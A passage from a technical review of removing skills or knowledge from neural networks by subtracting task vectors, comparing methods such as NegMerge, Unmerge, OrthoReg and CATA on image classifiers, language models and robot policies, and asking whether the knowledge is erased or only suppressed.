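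But it requires a vector trained from θ0, before the network knew the target task. Ordinary negation instead fine-tunes a model that already has the ability. If the toy network already answered every target example with an output of the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1, its hinge loss would be zero, and so would the task vector. The failed attempts to remove the Harry Potter books from the MUSE models look much like this case.

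### Proofs that start from pre-trained weights

Two other theorems address settings closer to ordinary negation. The one in *Task Vector Bases* covers subtraction directly from pre-trained weights and doesn't require a one-layer network, but it bounds only the damage to the control task. It assumes that fine-tuning has reached a point where the loss is flat and that the task vectors are short, whereas Li and colleagues derive the properties of their vectors from the training process.

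Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, study transformers with several layers. They prove that a sufficiently wide one stays close to its linear approximation when fine-tuning starts from pre-trained weights. However, they define negation as θ_ft − τ, which is the pre-trained model. Their negation result is therefore that the model had a larger error on the task before fine-tuning than after. The result doesn't cover subtracting τ from the pre-trained weights θ0, and they test only addition in their experiments.

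Their linear approximation might also hold for a small step to θ0 − λτ, in which case the kernel account would again explain why the target fails. But their proof assumes that pre-training began from random weights and, in a wide enough network, moved them only slightly. The neural tangent kernel then barely changes during pre-training, so the theory can't explain why task arithmetic works in pre-trained networks but not in random ones.

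## Experiments that alter the vector before subtracting it

Li and colleagues' proof implies that most of the changes in a task vector contribute little to forgetting, at least in a toy network. Several groups have tried to find the part of a real task vector that removes the target behavior and subtract only that part. If leaving out another part preserves performance on the control task, that part probably caused the damage.

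The methods are based on different guesses about what causes the collateral damage: noise from the fine-tuning run, general skills trained along with the target, or features that the target and control tasks share. In the CLIP experiments, the 95% rule keeps ImageNet accuracy almost fixed, so the benefit of a cleaner vector appears mainly as lower accuracy on the target.

### Changes that several runs agree on

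Fine-tuning on the same data with different settings produces different task vectors. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2025) suggest that changes with the same sign in every run belong to the task, while changes whose sign varies mostly reflect the settings. They fine-tuned CLIP 30 times on each target dataset, varying how they distorted the training images. They then averaged the entries that had the same sign in all 30 vectors, set the rest to zero, and subtracted the result.

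With three runs, for example, entries of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02 would become 0.02, while 0.03, −0.01 and 0.02 would become zero because their signs differ. Only 5% to 10% of the entries passed this test. Nearly half of all entries were already zero, partly because the researchers froze the attention layers.

The table gives average accuracy on the eight target tasks in percent, with ImageNet accuracy in parentheses.

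| Model | Best single vector | Average of all vectors | Agreeing entries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 23.6 (60.6) | 22.5 (60.6) | 20.8 (60.4) |
| ViT-B/16 | 20.6 (64.0) | 21.5 (64.6) | 19.2 (64.5) |
| ViT-L/14 | 19.2 (72.1) | 18.1 (71.9) | 17.3 (72.1) |

This comparison is fair because the single vector comes from the best of the same 30 runs. The improvement over it is small, at 1.4 to 2.9 points. Six other collections of training settings for ViT-B/32 gave improvements of 1.0 to 2.1 points. Simple averaging, which should also cancel noise, achieved part of the improvement in two of the three models.

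Kim and colleagues tried subtracting only the entries whose signs disagreed across runs. In ViT-B/32, this lowered average target accuracy from 48.1% to 27.0%, at about the same ImageNet accuracy as before. These entries could therefore produce more than three-quarters of the forgetting by themselves, far more than expected if they were only noise. One reason may be that the test for agreement is so strict that an entry counts as disagreeing even if it is positive in 29 runs and negative in one.

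The disagreeing entries do seem to cause much of the damage when the vector is added, where no rule limits the loss on ImageNet. Adding the best single vector for cars raised accuracy on cars from 59.6% to 86.6% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 52.7%. Adding only the agreeing entries raised accuracy on cars to 87.1% and lowered ImageNet accuracy to 61.7%, which avoided nearly two-thirds of the loss. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, since a vector trained with Ilharco and colleagues' original settings reached 85.0% on cars and left ImageNet accuracy at 58.6%.

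It also matters which part of the vector remains. *Task Vector Bases* includes a control that simplifies the task vectors with a random projection, and subtracting the result makes the model forget almost nothing. Simplifying a vector is therefore not enough to make it work better.

### General skills inside a toxic vector

Training a language model on toxic comments also trains it in grammar, spelling and staying on topic. Subtracting the resulting vector might weaken those skills along with the toxicity. *Ethos* (2024) tried to avoid this by splitting the task vector into components along the main directions of the pre-trained weights and subtracting only the components it attributed to the unwanted behavior.

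Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, use other fine-tuned models to find the general part of the toxic vector. Within each weight matrix, a task vector changes the layer's output only along certain directions. If a vector for an unrelated task changes the output along nearly the same direction, they count that direction as shared and remove it from the toxic vector.

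Suppose the toxic vector changes a layer's output along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a physics vector changes it along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first direction is shared, so the method subtracts only the toxic vector's changes along (0, 1, 0). Real directions rarely match exactly. To find near matches, the researchers multiply the matrices that project onto each vector's directions:

P = P1P2

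Each eigenvalue of P is the squared cosine of an angle between the two sets of directions. Values above 0.85, which correspond to angles below about 23 degrees, count as shared.

They made toxic vectors for Llama-2-7B from two datasets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. They then removed what these vectors shared with other fine-tuned versions of the model, including some trained on physics problems, clinical notes and questions about the Roman Empire. The control score is the average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and multilingual question answering.

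| Version | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Control average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Plain subtraction | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Subtraction without the shared part | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

The last row has two control averages, one for each toxic vector. The paper describes the ToxiGen result as 47% less toxicity, but the score fell by 47 points, or 59% of its original value.

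Plain subtraction removed less toxicity and did more damage, as one would expect if the toxic vector contained general skills. However, Damirchi and colleagues took some of the baseline scores from an earlier paper, and they didn't hold the damage to a common limit as the 95% rule does. Their method also needs a collection of other fine-tuned models, while plain subtraction needs only one.

Comparing different collections of models is more informative, because the method is otherwise the same. The control scores fell fastest as λ grew when the collection had only two chat models. They fell more slowly with all the available models, which also gave the best balance between toxicity and control scores. Removing directions also shortens the vector, but shortening it evenly would have the same effect as lowering λ and wouldn't improve the balance. The researchers did not test whether removing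 the same number of random directions would help as well.

An experiment on CLIP supports the idea that the shared part holds general skills. Damirchi and colleagues extracted what the vectors for three broad image datasets had in common and added it to the pre-trained model. ImageNet accuracy rose by more than half a point, although they hadn't added an ImageNet vector. The parts unique to each dataset had almost no effect on ImageNet accuracy. Subtracting only a unique part should therefore barely reduce it, but they didn't try negation on images.

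### Orthogonal updates

Liu and colleagues alter the fine-tuning itself. In their theory, weight disentanglement comes from task-feature specialization, but real tasks share features. They therefore try to limit interference by adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + s Σ ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

Here ΔW is the change in one weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, s sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over the layers. The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are at right angles to each other and have length 1. This method is called OrthoReg.

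The paper argues that the penalty also pushes the vectors of different tasks toward right angles. The proof treats the updates for two tasks as independent random draws, which is a strong assumption for runs that start from the same model. In the paper's measurements, though, the penalty did bring the task vectors closer to right angles.

The table shows accuracy on the target tasks in percent, with ImageNet accuracy in parentheses, under the 95% rule.

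| Model and fine-tuning | ImageNet before | Ordinary vector | Vector trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, all weights | 66.70 | 25.05 (63.91) | 18.55 (64.07) |
| ViT-B/16, all weights | 68.34 | 20.29 (66.38) | 19.51 (67.42) |
| ViT-L/14, all weights | 77.44 | 18.09 (74.39) | 16.33 (75.39) |
| ViT-L/14, attention only | 77.44 | 24.85 (76.42) | 14.67 (75.40) |

In the last row, the penalty lowered target accuracy by a further 10.18 points but doubled the drop on ImageNet, from 1.02 points to 2.04. Even so, the paper highlights this row and describes it as not compromising ImageNet performance.

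The ordinary vector in that row was probably too short to lower ImageNet accuracy to the permitted limit. When Liu and colleagues relaxed that limit from 95% to 90% and then 80% of the original accuracy, the vector's scores stayed at exactly 24.85% and 76.42%. This would happen if the search for λ had already reached its upper limit, which was 1 in their addition experiments. The penalty pulls the columns of each update toward length 1, so it may have produced a longer vector, which would change the model more at the same λ. Much of the 10.18 points could then come from this larger change.

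The penalty helped more consistently when all the weights were fine-tuned, improving both scores in all three models. In ViT-L/14, it lowered accuracy on the target tasks by a further 1.76 points and preserved one more point of accuracy on ImageNet. However, it adds a setting to tune, the penalty's strength, which the researchers chose using validation data.

These results support overlap as the cause only indirectly. Subtracting a single task vector preserves ImageNet accuracy if that vector is orthogonal to the gradients for ImageNet pictures. Making it orthogonal to the task vectors for cars or digits does not guarantee this. Liu and colleagues connect the two conditions by arguing that the gradient for a typical picture points in nearly the same direction as the vector for its own task. In linearized models, where target accuracy was already much lower, the penalty helped by at most 1.84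 points, so it may remove some of the same interference that linearization does.

### Overlap with the data to keep

None of these methods makes the vector using examples of what the model should remember. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* introduces PerTA, which scales each entry of the task vector by how much the corresponding weight matters for forgetting compared with retention. The idea is that plain subtraction does damage by changing weights that the remaining knowledge depends on. PerTA's good results on TOFU fit this idea, but estimating which weights matter for retention takes information that plain subtraction doesn't use.

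In *UNMERGE*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) measure the overlap directly. They start with an image classifier trained on all its classes together and try to make it forget some of them. They run images from the forgotten and retained classes through the model and record the inputs to each layer, rather than fine-tuning on the forgotten classes. Each training step changes a layer's weights along the directions of that layer's inputs, so the input directions from the forgotten images show which part of the model's total weight change those images could have produced.

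The method subtracts less of that change along directions that the retained images also use. In the exact solution, the share it takes along each direction is

share = 1 / (1 + γ + ρσ²)

where σ runs from 0 for a direction that the retained images don't use to 1 for one they fully share. The number ρ sets the penalty on overlap, and γ limits the overall size of the edit. With γ = 0 and ρ = 4, the method takes all of the change along an unshared direction but only a fifth along a fully shared one. It then multiplies the resulting vector by λ and subtracts it from the trained model. In practice, the researchers stop the calculation before it reaches the exact solution.

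They tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, by making it forget groups of five related CIFAR-100 classes, such as trees or aquatic mammals. Because they knew which images to forget, they could compare the edited model with one retrained without those images. The table gives average accuracy over three groups, in percent, for models that started from pre-trained weights.

| Version | Forgotten classes | Retained classes | Test images |
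|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forgotten classes | 0.00 | 99.98 | 80.52 |
| Plain subtraction | 2.27 | 95.10 | 72.81 |
| NegMerge | 3.43 | 95.83 | 73.52 |
| Earlier projection method | 0.32 | 99.39 | 77.62 |
| Unmerge | 0.11 | 99.80 | 79.31 |

Plain subtraction left test accuracy 7.7 points below the retrained model, while Unmerge left it 1.2 points below. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, removing cats and dogs left a gap of 11.9 points with plain subtraction and 0.9 points with Unmerge.

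Unmerge has an advantage in these tests because it uses the retained images, while plain subtraction and NegMerge use only the images to forget. NegMerge was also disadvantaged because Tang and colleagues gave it three fine-tuning runs instead of 30. With three runs, an entry whose sign is random still passes the agreement test a quarter of the time. The earlier projection method is a fairer comparison, since it also uses images from both groups and needs no training. Unmerge's test accuracy was 1.7 points higher than that method's on CIFAR-100 and about ten points higher on Tiny ImageNet.

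The best evidence about the cause comes from an experiment in which Tang and colleagues removed each term of Unmerge in turn and searched for a new λ each time. The penalty on overlap accounted for essentially all of the improvement over subtracting everything along the forgotten images' directions. Both versions use the same model and data, so this is a direct test of whether avoiding shared directions reduces the damage.

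The overlap was largest in the early layers, where σ averaged between 0.8 and 1.0, and fell to between 0.4 and 0.6 in the last block of layers. Leaving the first 35 or more convolutional layers unedited preserved the forgetting and raised accuracy on retained classes and test images by 2 to 5 points. Early layers of image models detect edges and textures, which the models need to recognize almost any class.

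Unmerge can remove a concept but not individual examples of it. When Tang and colleagues tried to use it to make a model forget a random selection of tree pictures, the edit did almost nothing. Those pictures have nothing in common that the remaining tree pictures lack, so there is no separate direction to subtract.

The comparison with retraining also shows that distance between weights is a poor measure of how closely an edited model matches a retrained one. The distance between the original and retrained models was 0.75 times the retrained model's total weight change, and the edit barely changed this distance. Two models retrained separately were 0.72 to 0.73 apart on the same scale. Comparing outputs distinguishes the methods better. On forgotten pictures, one version of Unmerge gave outputs closer to the retrained model's than did methods that train on wrong labels.

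### Noise, general skills or overlap

Noise from fine-tuning seems to explain only a small part of the damage from ordinary negation. Keeping only the entries that agreed between runs lowered CLIP's target accuracy by one to three points, while linearization lowered it by about ten or more in most comparisons. The entries that NegMerge discards may not be noise. In ViT-B/32, NegMerge zeroed 73% of the entries in the first third of the layers and 63% in the last third. Kim and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning disturbs general knowledge more easily in the early layers, which is also where Tang and colleagues found the most overlap in ResNet-50. Disagreement between runs could thus be a rough sign of weights that many tasks share, in which case NegMerge would work partly by avoiding overlap.

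General skills are harder to separate from overlap, because a skill that helps with both toxic comments and physics problems usually involves shared features. Adding the vector can help distinguish the two explanations. If fine-tuning on cars improved CLIP's general ability to recognize objects, adding the car vector should raise ImageNet accuracy and subtracting it should lower it. In Kim and colleagues' tests, adding and subtracting the vector both lowered accuracy. Damirchi and colleagues added three vectors from broad image datasets, and only one raised ImageNet accuracy. For most of these vectors, then, the damage looks more like interference with shared features than the loss of a skill that fine-tuning had strengthened.

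The same test would be useful for toxicity. If adding the toxic vector improved a language model's reasoning scores, that would be evidence that the vector contains general skills. Damirchi and colleagues report control scores only for subtraction, so general skills remain a plausible cause there.

Overlap has the strongest support, but the evidence comes mainly from image classifiers that forget whole classes. Tang and colleagues ran only a preliminary test on a language model, a version of Llama with 3 billion weights, using the fictional authors in TOFU. The edited model scored 0.630 for general usefulness, compared with 0.650 for a model trained only on the authors to remember. Its forgetting score, the p-value of a test for differences between the two models' outputs, was 0.13, which is not a significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05. RMU, the strongest of the other unlearning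 methods that Tang and colleagues ran with default settings, did about as well, with 0.633 for usefulness and 0.09 for forgetting. The result is only weak evidence that avoiding overlap gives an advantage in language models.

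## Stress tests: larger steps, repeated subtraction and robot policies

In most of the experiments so far, researchers subtracted one vector, kept λ small enough to preserve performance on a chosen control task, and scored each answer separately. Performance on control tasks drops much more when they take larger steps, subtract several vectors, or test a model whose mistakes affect its later inputs.

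### Larger steps

In October 2026, Park and Cho published a sweep of λ up to 4. They transferred edits between CLIP-style models with different designs or training. The weights of such models don't correspond entry by entry, so they couldn't simply subtract one model's task vector from another model's weights. Instead, they took a set of pictures and class names and measured how similar the first model rated each picture and each name before and after fine-tuning. The differences form a table with one row per picture and one column per name, whatever the size of the model.

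They then calculated a matrix A that produces roughly the same differences in a second model. If f(x) is the list of numbers that the second model computes for picture x, the edit is

f_new(x) = f(x) − λA f(x)

In four of the six models, this edit could be built into the last layer's weights without changing the network's structure. The method needs images and class names from the target task, but no labels. Because it changes only one layer, the sweep provides only indirect evidence about ordinary negation.

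The table gives average accuracy in percent over 160 combinations of target task, source model and edited model.

| λ | Removed task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| 1 | 25.4 | 71.9 | 63.1 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 58.9 | 47.0 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 34.2 | 21.6 |

Going from λ = 2 to λ = 4 removed only 8 more points from the target and cost each control about 25.

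Park and Cho also subtracted ordinary task vectors from the models that had produced them. At λ = 1, average accuracy fell by 30.1 points on the target task, 1.6 on ImageNet and 13.4 on CIFAR-100. At λ = 1.5, it fell by 35.7, 2.9 and 22.7 points. Average ImageNet accuracy was still 68.6%, which satisfies the 95% rule, but the models had lost nearly 30% of their CIFAR-100 accuracy. Checking only ImageNet accuracy, the standard control for CLIP, can therefore miss most of the collateral damage.

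Fine-tuning alone also lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy, by 7.1 points on average, but barely affected ImageNet accuracy. Most of the CIFAR-100 loss came from two tasks, traffic signs (30.8 points) and house numbers (17.7). Adding and subtracting the vectors both lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy on average, which again suggests interference.

### Why robots are a harder test

A vision-language-action policy is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published a detailed test of subtraction on such policies. They tested in closed loop, meaning the policy controlled the robot until it completed the task or failed.

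A robot's movement changes what its camera sees next, so a small error can put the arm in a position that rarely occurred in training, where further errors are more likely. CLIP doesn't have this problem, because mislabeling one picture doesn't affect the next. Suppose an edit adds a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at every step. The policy would be right 99% of the time when tested on single steps, but it would succeed over 100 steps only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time.

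Wang and colleagues found a case where the edit with the smaller increase in single-step error hurt task success more. Subtracting the vector for opening a drawer raised the policy's loss on recorded demonstrations by 0.09, but the policy still put a wine bottle on a cabinet in 90% of attempts. Adding that vector and one other raised the loss by only 0.05, but success with the wine bottle fell to zero.

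### Ten skills, removed one at a time

The main policy, MergeVLA, has about 1.4 billion weights and can perform ten tasks in a simulated kitchen. The task vector for each task comes from fine-tuning a copy of the base model on that task alone. Subtracting this vector from the policy that had learned all ten tasks produced an edited policy, which attempted every task 20 times.

A skill counted as suppressed if its success rate fell to 20% or less. The other nine skills served as controls and counted as partly kept if their success rates still averaged at least 40%. The table gives the results at λ = 1, and its last column compares success on the other skills with the unedited policy's success on them.

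| Outcome | Removed skills | Success on removed skill | Control success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, controls partly kept | Open middle drawer; wine bottle on cabinet; open top drawer and put bowl inside; push plate; cream cheese in bowl | 0–15% | 44–65% |
| Resisted | Bowl on stove; turn on stove; bowl on cabinet | 100%, 100%, 30% | 44%, 37%, 10% |
| All skills failed | Bowl on plate; wine bottle on rack | 0% | 0% |

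The paper says control performance stayed high for the three skills that subtraction failed to remove, but its own figures contradict this. Subtracting the vector for turning on the stove left that skill at 100% and reduced the nine control skills to 37% of their original success.

The outcome also depends on the policy. Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test on π0.5, a policy with 3 billion weights that generates movements by a different method. Subtraction reduced its success rate to 0% on both turning on the stove and putting the bowl on the stove, two skills that had resisted removal in MergeVLA. Removing the bowl-on-plate skill had disabled MergeVLA completely, but in π0.5 the other three skills tested still averaged 68%. In OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion weights, subtraction eliminated all three skills that the policy had performed well enough to test, and the controls averaged 51%.

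For MergeVLA's five suppressed skills, the researchers chose the smallest λ that reduced the success rate to zero. They then tested the edited policies from 20 new starting states.

| Removed skill | λ | Success on removed skill | Control success kept | Success on worst control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open middle drawer | 0.75 | 0% | 78% | 35% |
| Wine bottle on cabinet | 1.0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Open top drawer, put bowl inside | 1.0 | 0% | 48% | 0% |
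| Push plate | 1.0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Cream cheese in bowl | 1.25 | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Success on all five targets stayed at 0%, although 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. The policies kept an average of 52% of their success on the controls, and four of the five edits eliminated at least one other skill.

Eliminating the last few successes on a target skill can badly damage other skills. At λ = 1, the policy still succeeded at the cream cheese skill 15% of the time and kept 64% of its success on the other skills. Raising λ to 1.25 eliminated the remaining cream cheese successes, along with nearly everything else the policy could do. For the middle drawer, success was already zero at λ = 0.75, so raising λ to 1 brought no benefit and cut average success on three controls from 75% to 38%.

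The edit also disabled the skill under other phrasings. The unedited policy followed three rewordings of the drawer instruction 80% to 95% of the time, and the edited policy failed all of them. Even so, brief retraining restored the skill.

### Comparison with retraining and random changes

Wang and colleagues compared subtraction with other ways to remove the drawer skill. They tried gradient ascent on demonstrations of the skill, as well as NegGrad+ and Gradient-Difference, which combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on the skills to keep. They also retrained a policy without the drawer skill. Every method reduced success on the drawer skill to 0%, so the table shows only success on the nine controls.

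| Method | Average control | Worst control |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 93.3% | 85% |
| Subtraction | 73.9% | 35% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% |
| NegGrad+ | 66.1% | 0% |
| Gradient-Difference | 88.3% | 35% |
| Retraining without the skill | 95.6% | 85% |

Subtraction did better than one of the two methods that train on the skills to keep, and it used no data during the edit. But the drawer was the skill that subtraction removed with the least damage, so the comparison favors subtraction. The researchers tried only one training budget for each gradient method. Subtraction takes less than a second, but training the copy used to compute each vector took 6 to 18 hours on a graphics processor.

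One experiment tested whether the vector's direction matters by making changes of equal size to the original policy. Subtracting the drawer vector lowered success on the drawer task to 0% and left a control skill, putting the bowl on the stove, at 100%. Adding the same vector gave 50% on the drawer task and 90% on the control. With a random vector, success on the drawer task was 75%. The direction clearly matters, but if the policy behaved like a linearized model, adding the vector should have strengthened the drawer skill. Instead, it halved the success rate.

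Putting the bowl on the stove is an unusually robust control. In an earlier test with two more controls, average control success was 38% after subtracting the drawer vector and 73% with the random vector. Subtraction removed the target more effectively than a random change of the same size, but it also damaged the other skills more.

### Right angles do not protect the other skills

The ten skill vectors are almost perpendicular to each other, with an average cosine of 0.011. The small differences in cosine between pairs did not predict the damage. Among eight of the skills, the rank correlation between cosine and the loss in control success was −0.03.

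Comparing different sets of tasks gave the same result. Average cosines were between 0.013 and 0.014 in all four sets that Wang and colleagues tested, but average control success after subtraction ranged from 5.8% to 61.7%. The highest figure came from a set in which most edits failed to suppress their target and the one that succeeded also eliminated success on the control tasks, so it isn't a sign of selective removal.

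Under the kernel account, subtracting a task vector leaves a control task intact when the vector is at a right angle to the gradients of the control's outputs. The cosine between the two task vectors doesn't measure that angle, which would explain why the cosines are uninformative.

Shared movements may better predict which controls survive. In one set of tasks, the robot always puts an object in a basket, and only the object changes. Subtraction suppressed three of the four targets but left the controls at 5.8%. In a set of longer tasks with common sub-goals, it suppressed two of four and left the controls at 11.7%. These results fit the one-layer transformer proof, in which removing a task does more damage to tasks more similar to it. Wang and colleagues treat behavioral overlap as a hypothesis because none of their measurements reliably predicted which controls would survive.

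They had some success predicting which targets would fail. They made a small subtraction and scored each skill by how much this changed the policy's internal activations on that skill compared with the others. Across the ten kitchen skills, the score tracked how easily subtraction suppressed each skill fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But it gave no information about the controls, and in another set of tasks the only skill that subtraction suppressed had the lowest score.

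All of these tests took place in simulation, and the main tables use vectors from a single training run. Relying on one run is a serious limitation because the result can change a lot between runs. When the researchers trained the drawer vector three times with the same settings, subtraction at λ = 1 left success on the drawer at 0%, 70% and 5%. Another set of runs could sort the ten skills differently.

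### Removing several skills together

To remove several skills at once, one can subtract the sum of their vectors:

θ_new = θ − λ(τ1 + τ2 + … + τk)

When subtracting k vectors, Wang and colleagues set λ to 1/√k, which makes the total change as large as a single subtraction at λ = 1 if the vectors are perpendicular and equal in length. Removing the drawer and wine-bottle skills together suppressed both, but the remaining skills averaged only 10%. Subtracting three or more vectors reduced every skill to zero.

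Keeping the total change the same size doesn't keep the damage the same. If two vectors each push a control's output equally in the same harmful direction, subtracting both at λ = 0.71 shifts that output 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42 times as much as one full subtraction. For five vectors, the factor is 2.24. In MergeVLA, a single vector at λ = 1.5 was enough to disable every skill, so this shared damage could explain the collapse.

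Subtracting the vectors one after the other did not help. With only the drawer vector subtracted, the policy still put the bowl on the stove every time. Once the wine-bottle vector was also subtracted, success on all four skills tested fell to zero. Even when the vectors were adjusted to remove their overlap with each other or with the skills to keep, the policy failed at everything at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, the control stayed at 100%, but the policy still performed the target skills 15% to 40% of the time.

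### Requests that arrive over time

A developer may receive removal requests over months or years. One option is to save every task vector and rebuild the edited model from the original after each request. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, did this for five ImageNet classes in CLIP. As a baseline, they averaged the vectors received so far, which after T requests gives

θ_new = θ0 − λ(τ1 + τ2 + … + τT)/T

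In ViT-B/32, accuracy on the first class fell from 64% to 0% after the request to forget it, but had risen to 16% after the fifth request. Accuracy on the fifth class fell only from 90% to 34%.

Lin and colleagues attribute the return of forgotten knowledge to conflicts between vectors. If one request lowers a weight and another raises it, the changes partly cancel. Averaging also weakens each edit, since after five requests each vector is scaled by only λ/5. Forgotten classes could therefore return even if the vectors never conflicted.

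The paper's method, CATA, keeps only the largest entries of each vector. For each weight, it finds the sign with the larger total and averages only the entries with that sign. If three vectors have entries of 0.03, −0.01 and 0 for the same weight, plain averaging gives about 0.007, while CATA gives 0.03. CATA avoids much of the dilution as well as the conflict, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two problems matters more.

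With CATA, accuracy ended at 0% on the first four removed classes and 2% on the fifth. Accuracy on the classes to keep fell from 59.4% to 54.3%, while plain averaging lowered it only to 57.8%, so the more lasting removal caused more collateral damage. In the larger ViT-L/14, accuracy on one removed class still rose from 0% to 8% after the next request.

The other option is to subtract each new vector from the model that the previous requests produced. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on Phi-1.5 by removing four of TOFU's fictional authors per request. It compares plain subtraction with its own version, ALKN, and with gradient ascent combined with training on data to keep. The table gives a utility score that combines several measures of what the model should still know.

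| Method | Before | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | 0.524 | 0.483 | 0.458 | 0.387 | 0.325 | 0.296 |
| ALKN | 0.524 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.458 | 0.453 |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.443 | 0.349 | 0.225 | 0.081 |

Plain subtraction reduced the utility score by 8% after one request and by 43% after five, so a test with a single request would have given little indication of the larger loss.

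Wuerkaixi and colleagues suggest that earlier requests make later ones more harmful. Removing one group of authors also weakens the model's knowledge of the next group, so fine-tuning on that group must restore more. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. When p drops from 0.9 to 0.3, this factor grows from 0.1 to 0.7. The resulting task vector may be longer, and subtracting it then changes the model more than the removal requires. They measured the partial forgetting with a milder form of gradient ascent, so this explanation is plausible but untested for task vectors.

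ALKN sets an easier training goal for text the model has partly forgotten, steers each request toward different weights, and slows further changes to weights that earlier requests altered. With all three changes, the model lost 13% of its utility after five requests. Without the easier goal, utility fell to 0.335, the largest drop from removing any one change. That version also removed more of what the model knew about the authors, which may account for some of the extra loss. ALKN uses examples of what the model should remember, and not needing them is one of the main conveniences of plain subtraction.

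### Why gradient ascent diverges

Wuerkaixi and colleagues build on task vectors because fine-tuning tends to converge, while gradient ascent does not. They prove this for logistic regression, a simple classifier with two labels. In both methods, each example changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

Fine-tuning raises p and weakens the pushes, to 0.05 at p = 0.95, while gradient ascent lowers p and strengthens them, to 0.95 at p = 0.05. By the theorem, the fine-tuning loss approaches its minimum if the learning rate is small enough. Under gradient ascent, if different examples overlap little, the gradient never falls below a fixed positive size, so the weights keep moving and the loss grows without limit.

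Park and Cho's results with gradient ascent on CLIP fit this description. A short run lowered average accuracy on the removed task from 56.4% to 7.7% and left accuracy at 26.6% on CIFAR-100 and 55.7% on ImageNet. A longer run with a higher learning rate lowered accuracy on the removed task only slightly more, to 4.1%, but left accuracy at just 3.6% on CIFAR-100 and 28.1% on ImageNet.

The theorem applies only to the training that produces the task vector. It doesn't limit λ or the damage from subtracting the vector. Even a vector from well-behaved training can ruin a model if the step is too large. Developers can also limit the damage from gradient ascent by stopping it early or scaling down the change it makes.

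## Tests of whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed

A robot policy that fails to open a drawer 20 times in a row may have lost the skill, or it may still have nearly everything the skill requires. The success rate is the same either way, so telling suppression from erasure takes other evidence. Only some of that evidence comes from models edited by subtraction. The rest comes from other unlearning methods, which may leave more or less of the ability behind than subtraction does.

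### What the arithmetic implies

Anyone who has the task vector can undo the edit:

(θ0 − λτ) + λτ = θ0

Wang and colleagues checked this on their robot policy. With 32-bit numbers, all 1.25 billion weights they compared returned exactly to their original values. In the 16-bit format the policy runs in, about 8.5% of the weights were off, by at most 0.001.

It is tempting to conclude that subtraction can't erase anything. But the same reasoning applies to every change in weights, however destructive. Subtracting θ0 from itself sets all the weights to zero, and adding θ0 back restores the model. The all-zero network knows nothing, so the restored knowledge must come entirely from the vector. Reversibility therefore shows only that the edited weights and the task vector together contain the ability. Someone who downloads the edited model without the vector has just the edited weights, and the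 arithmetic doesn't say how much of the ability those still hold. (For CLIP and GPT-2 the question has little practical importance, since anyone can download the unedited versions.)

The kernel account seems to offer a stronger argument. In a linearized model, the gradients at θ0 act as fixed features of each input, and subtraction changes only how the model weights them, so fine-tuning can still use the same features afterward. In the earlier example, subtraction with λ = 1 lowers the target picture's score from 0.8 to −1.2, but the picture's gradient is still (1, 0). Raising the first weight by 2 restores the score, and training on target pictures pushes the weights in that direction.

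However, the edited model doesn't necessarily relearn the task faster than a model that never had the ability. Suppose a second linearized model has the same gradient but starts from a score of 0 because it never learned the task. It only has to raise the first weight by 0.8 to reach the same score, so it would get there sooner than the edited model. If an edited network relearns unusually fast, it's probably because its gradients suit the task better than the comparison model's do. The linear theory can't predict whether they do, because that depends on how each model acquired its features. In a real network the gradients also change with the weights, so a large enough subtraction could damage the features themselves.

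### Accuracy below chance

The pattern of wrong answers can show that some information survived. In Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, the largest CLIP model got only 2.69% of handwritten digits right after subtraction. Consider a model whose answers have nothing to do with the digit in the picture. If it gives answer c in a share q_c of cases, and digit c makes up a share p_c of the test pictures, its expected accuracy is

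Σ q_c p_c

If a model ignored the digit in the picture, its score would be a weighted average of the class shares, so it couldn't be lower than the smallest share. The rarest digit in the MNIST test set is 5, with 892 of the 10,000 pictures, so such a model would score about 9% or more, whichever answers it gave most often. The edited CLIP model scored less than a third of that, so its answers must still depend on the digit.

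The same inference doesn't work for the other very low scores, because a model that gives one rare answer to nearly every picture could also get them. The edited model got 6.71% on house numbers (SVHN), which also have ten possible answers. But 9s make up only about 6% of the test pictures, so a model that answered 9 every time would score about as low. On satellite images the edited model got 7.33%, and the smallest of the ten classes, pasture, makes up about 7.4% of that dataset.

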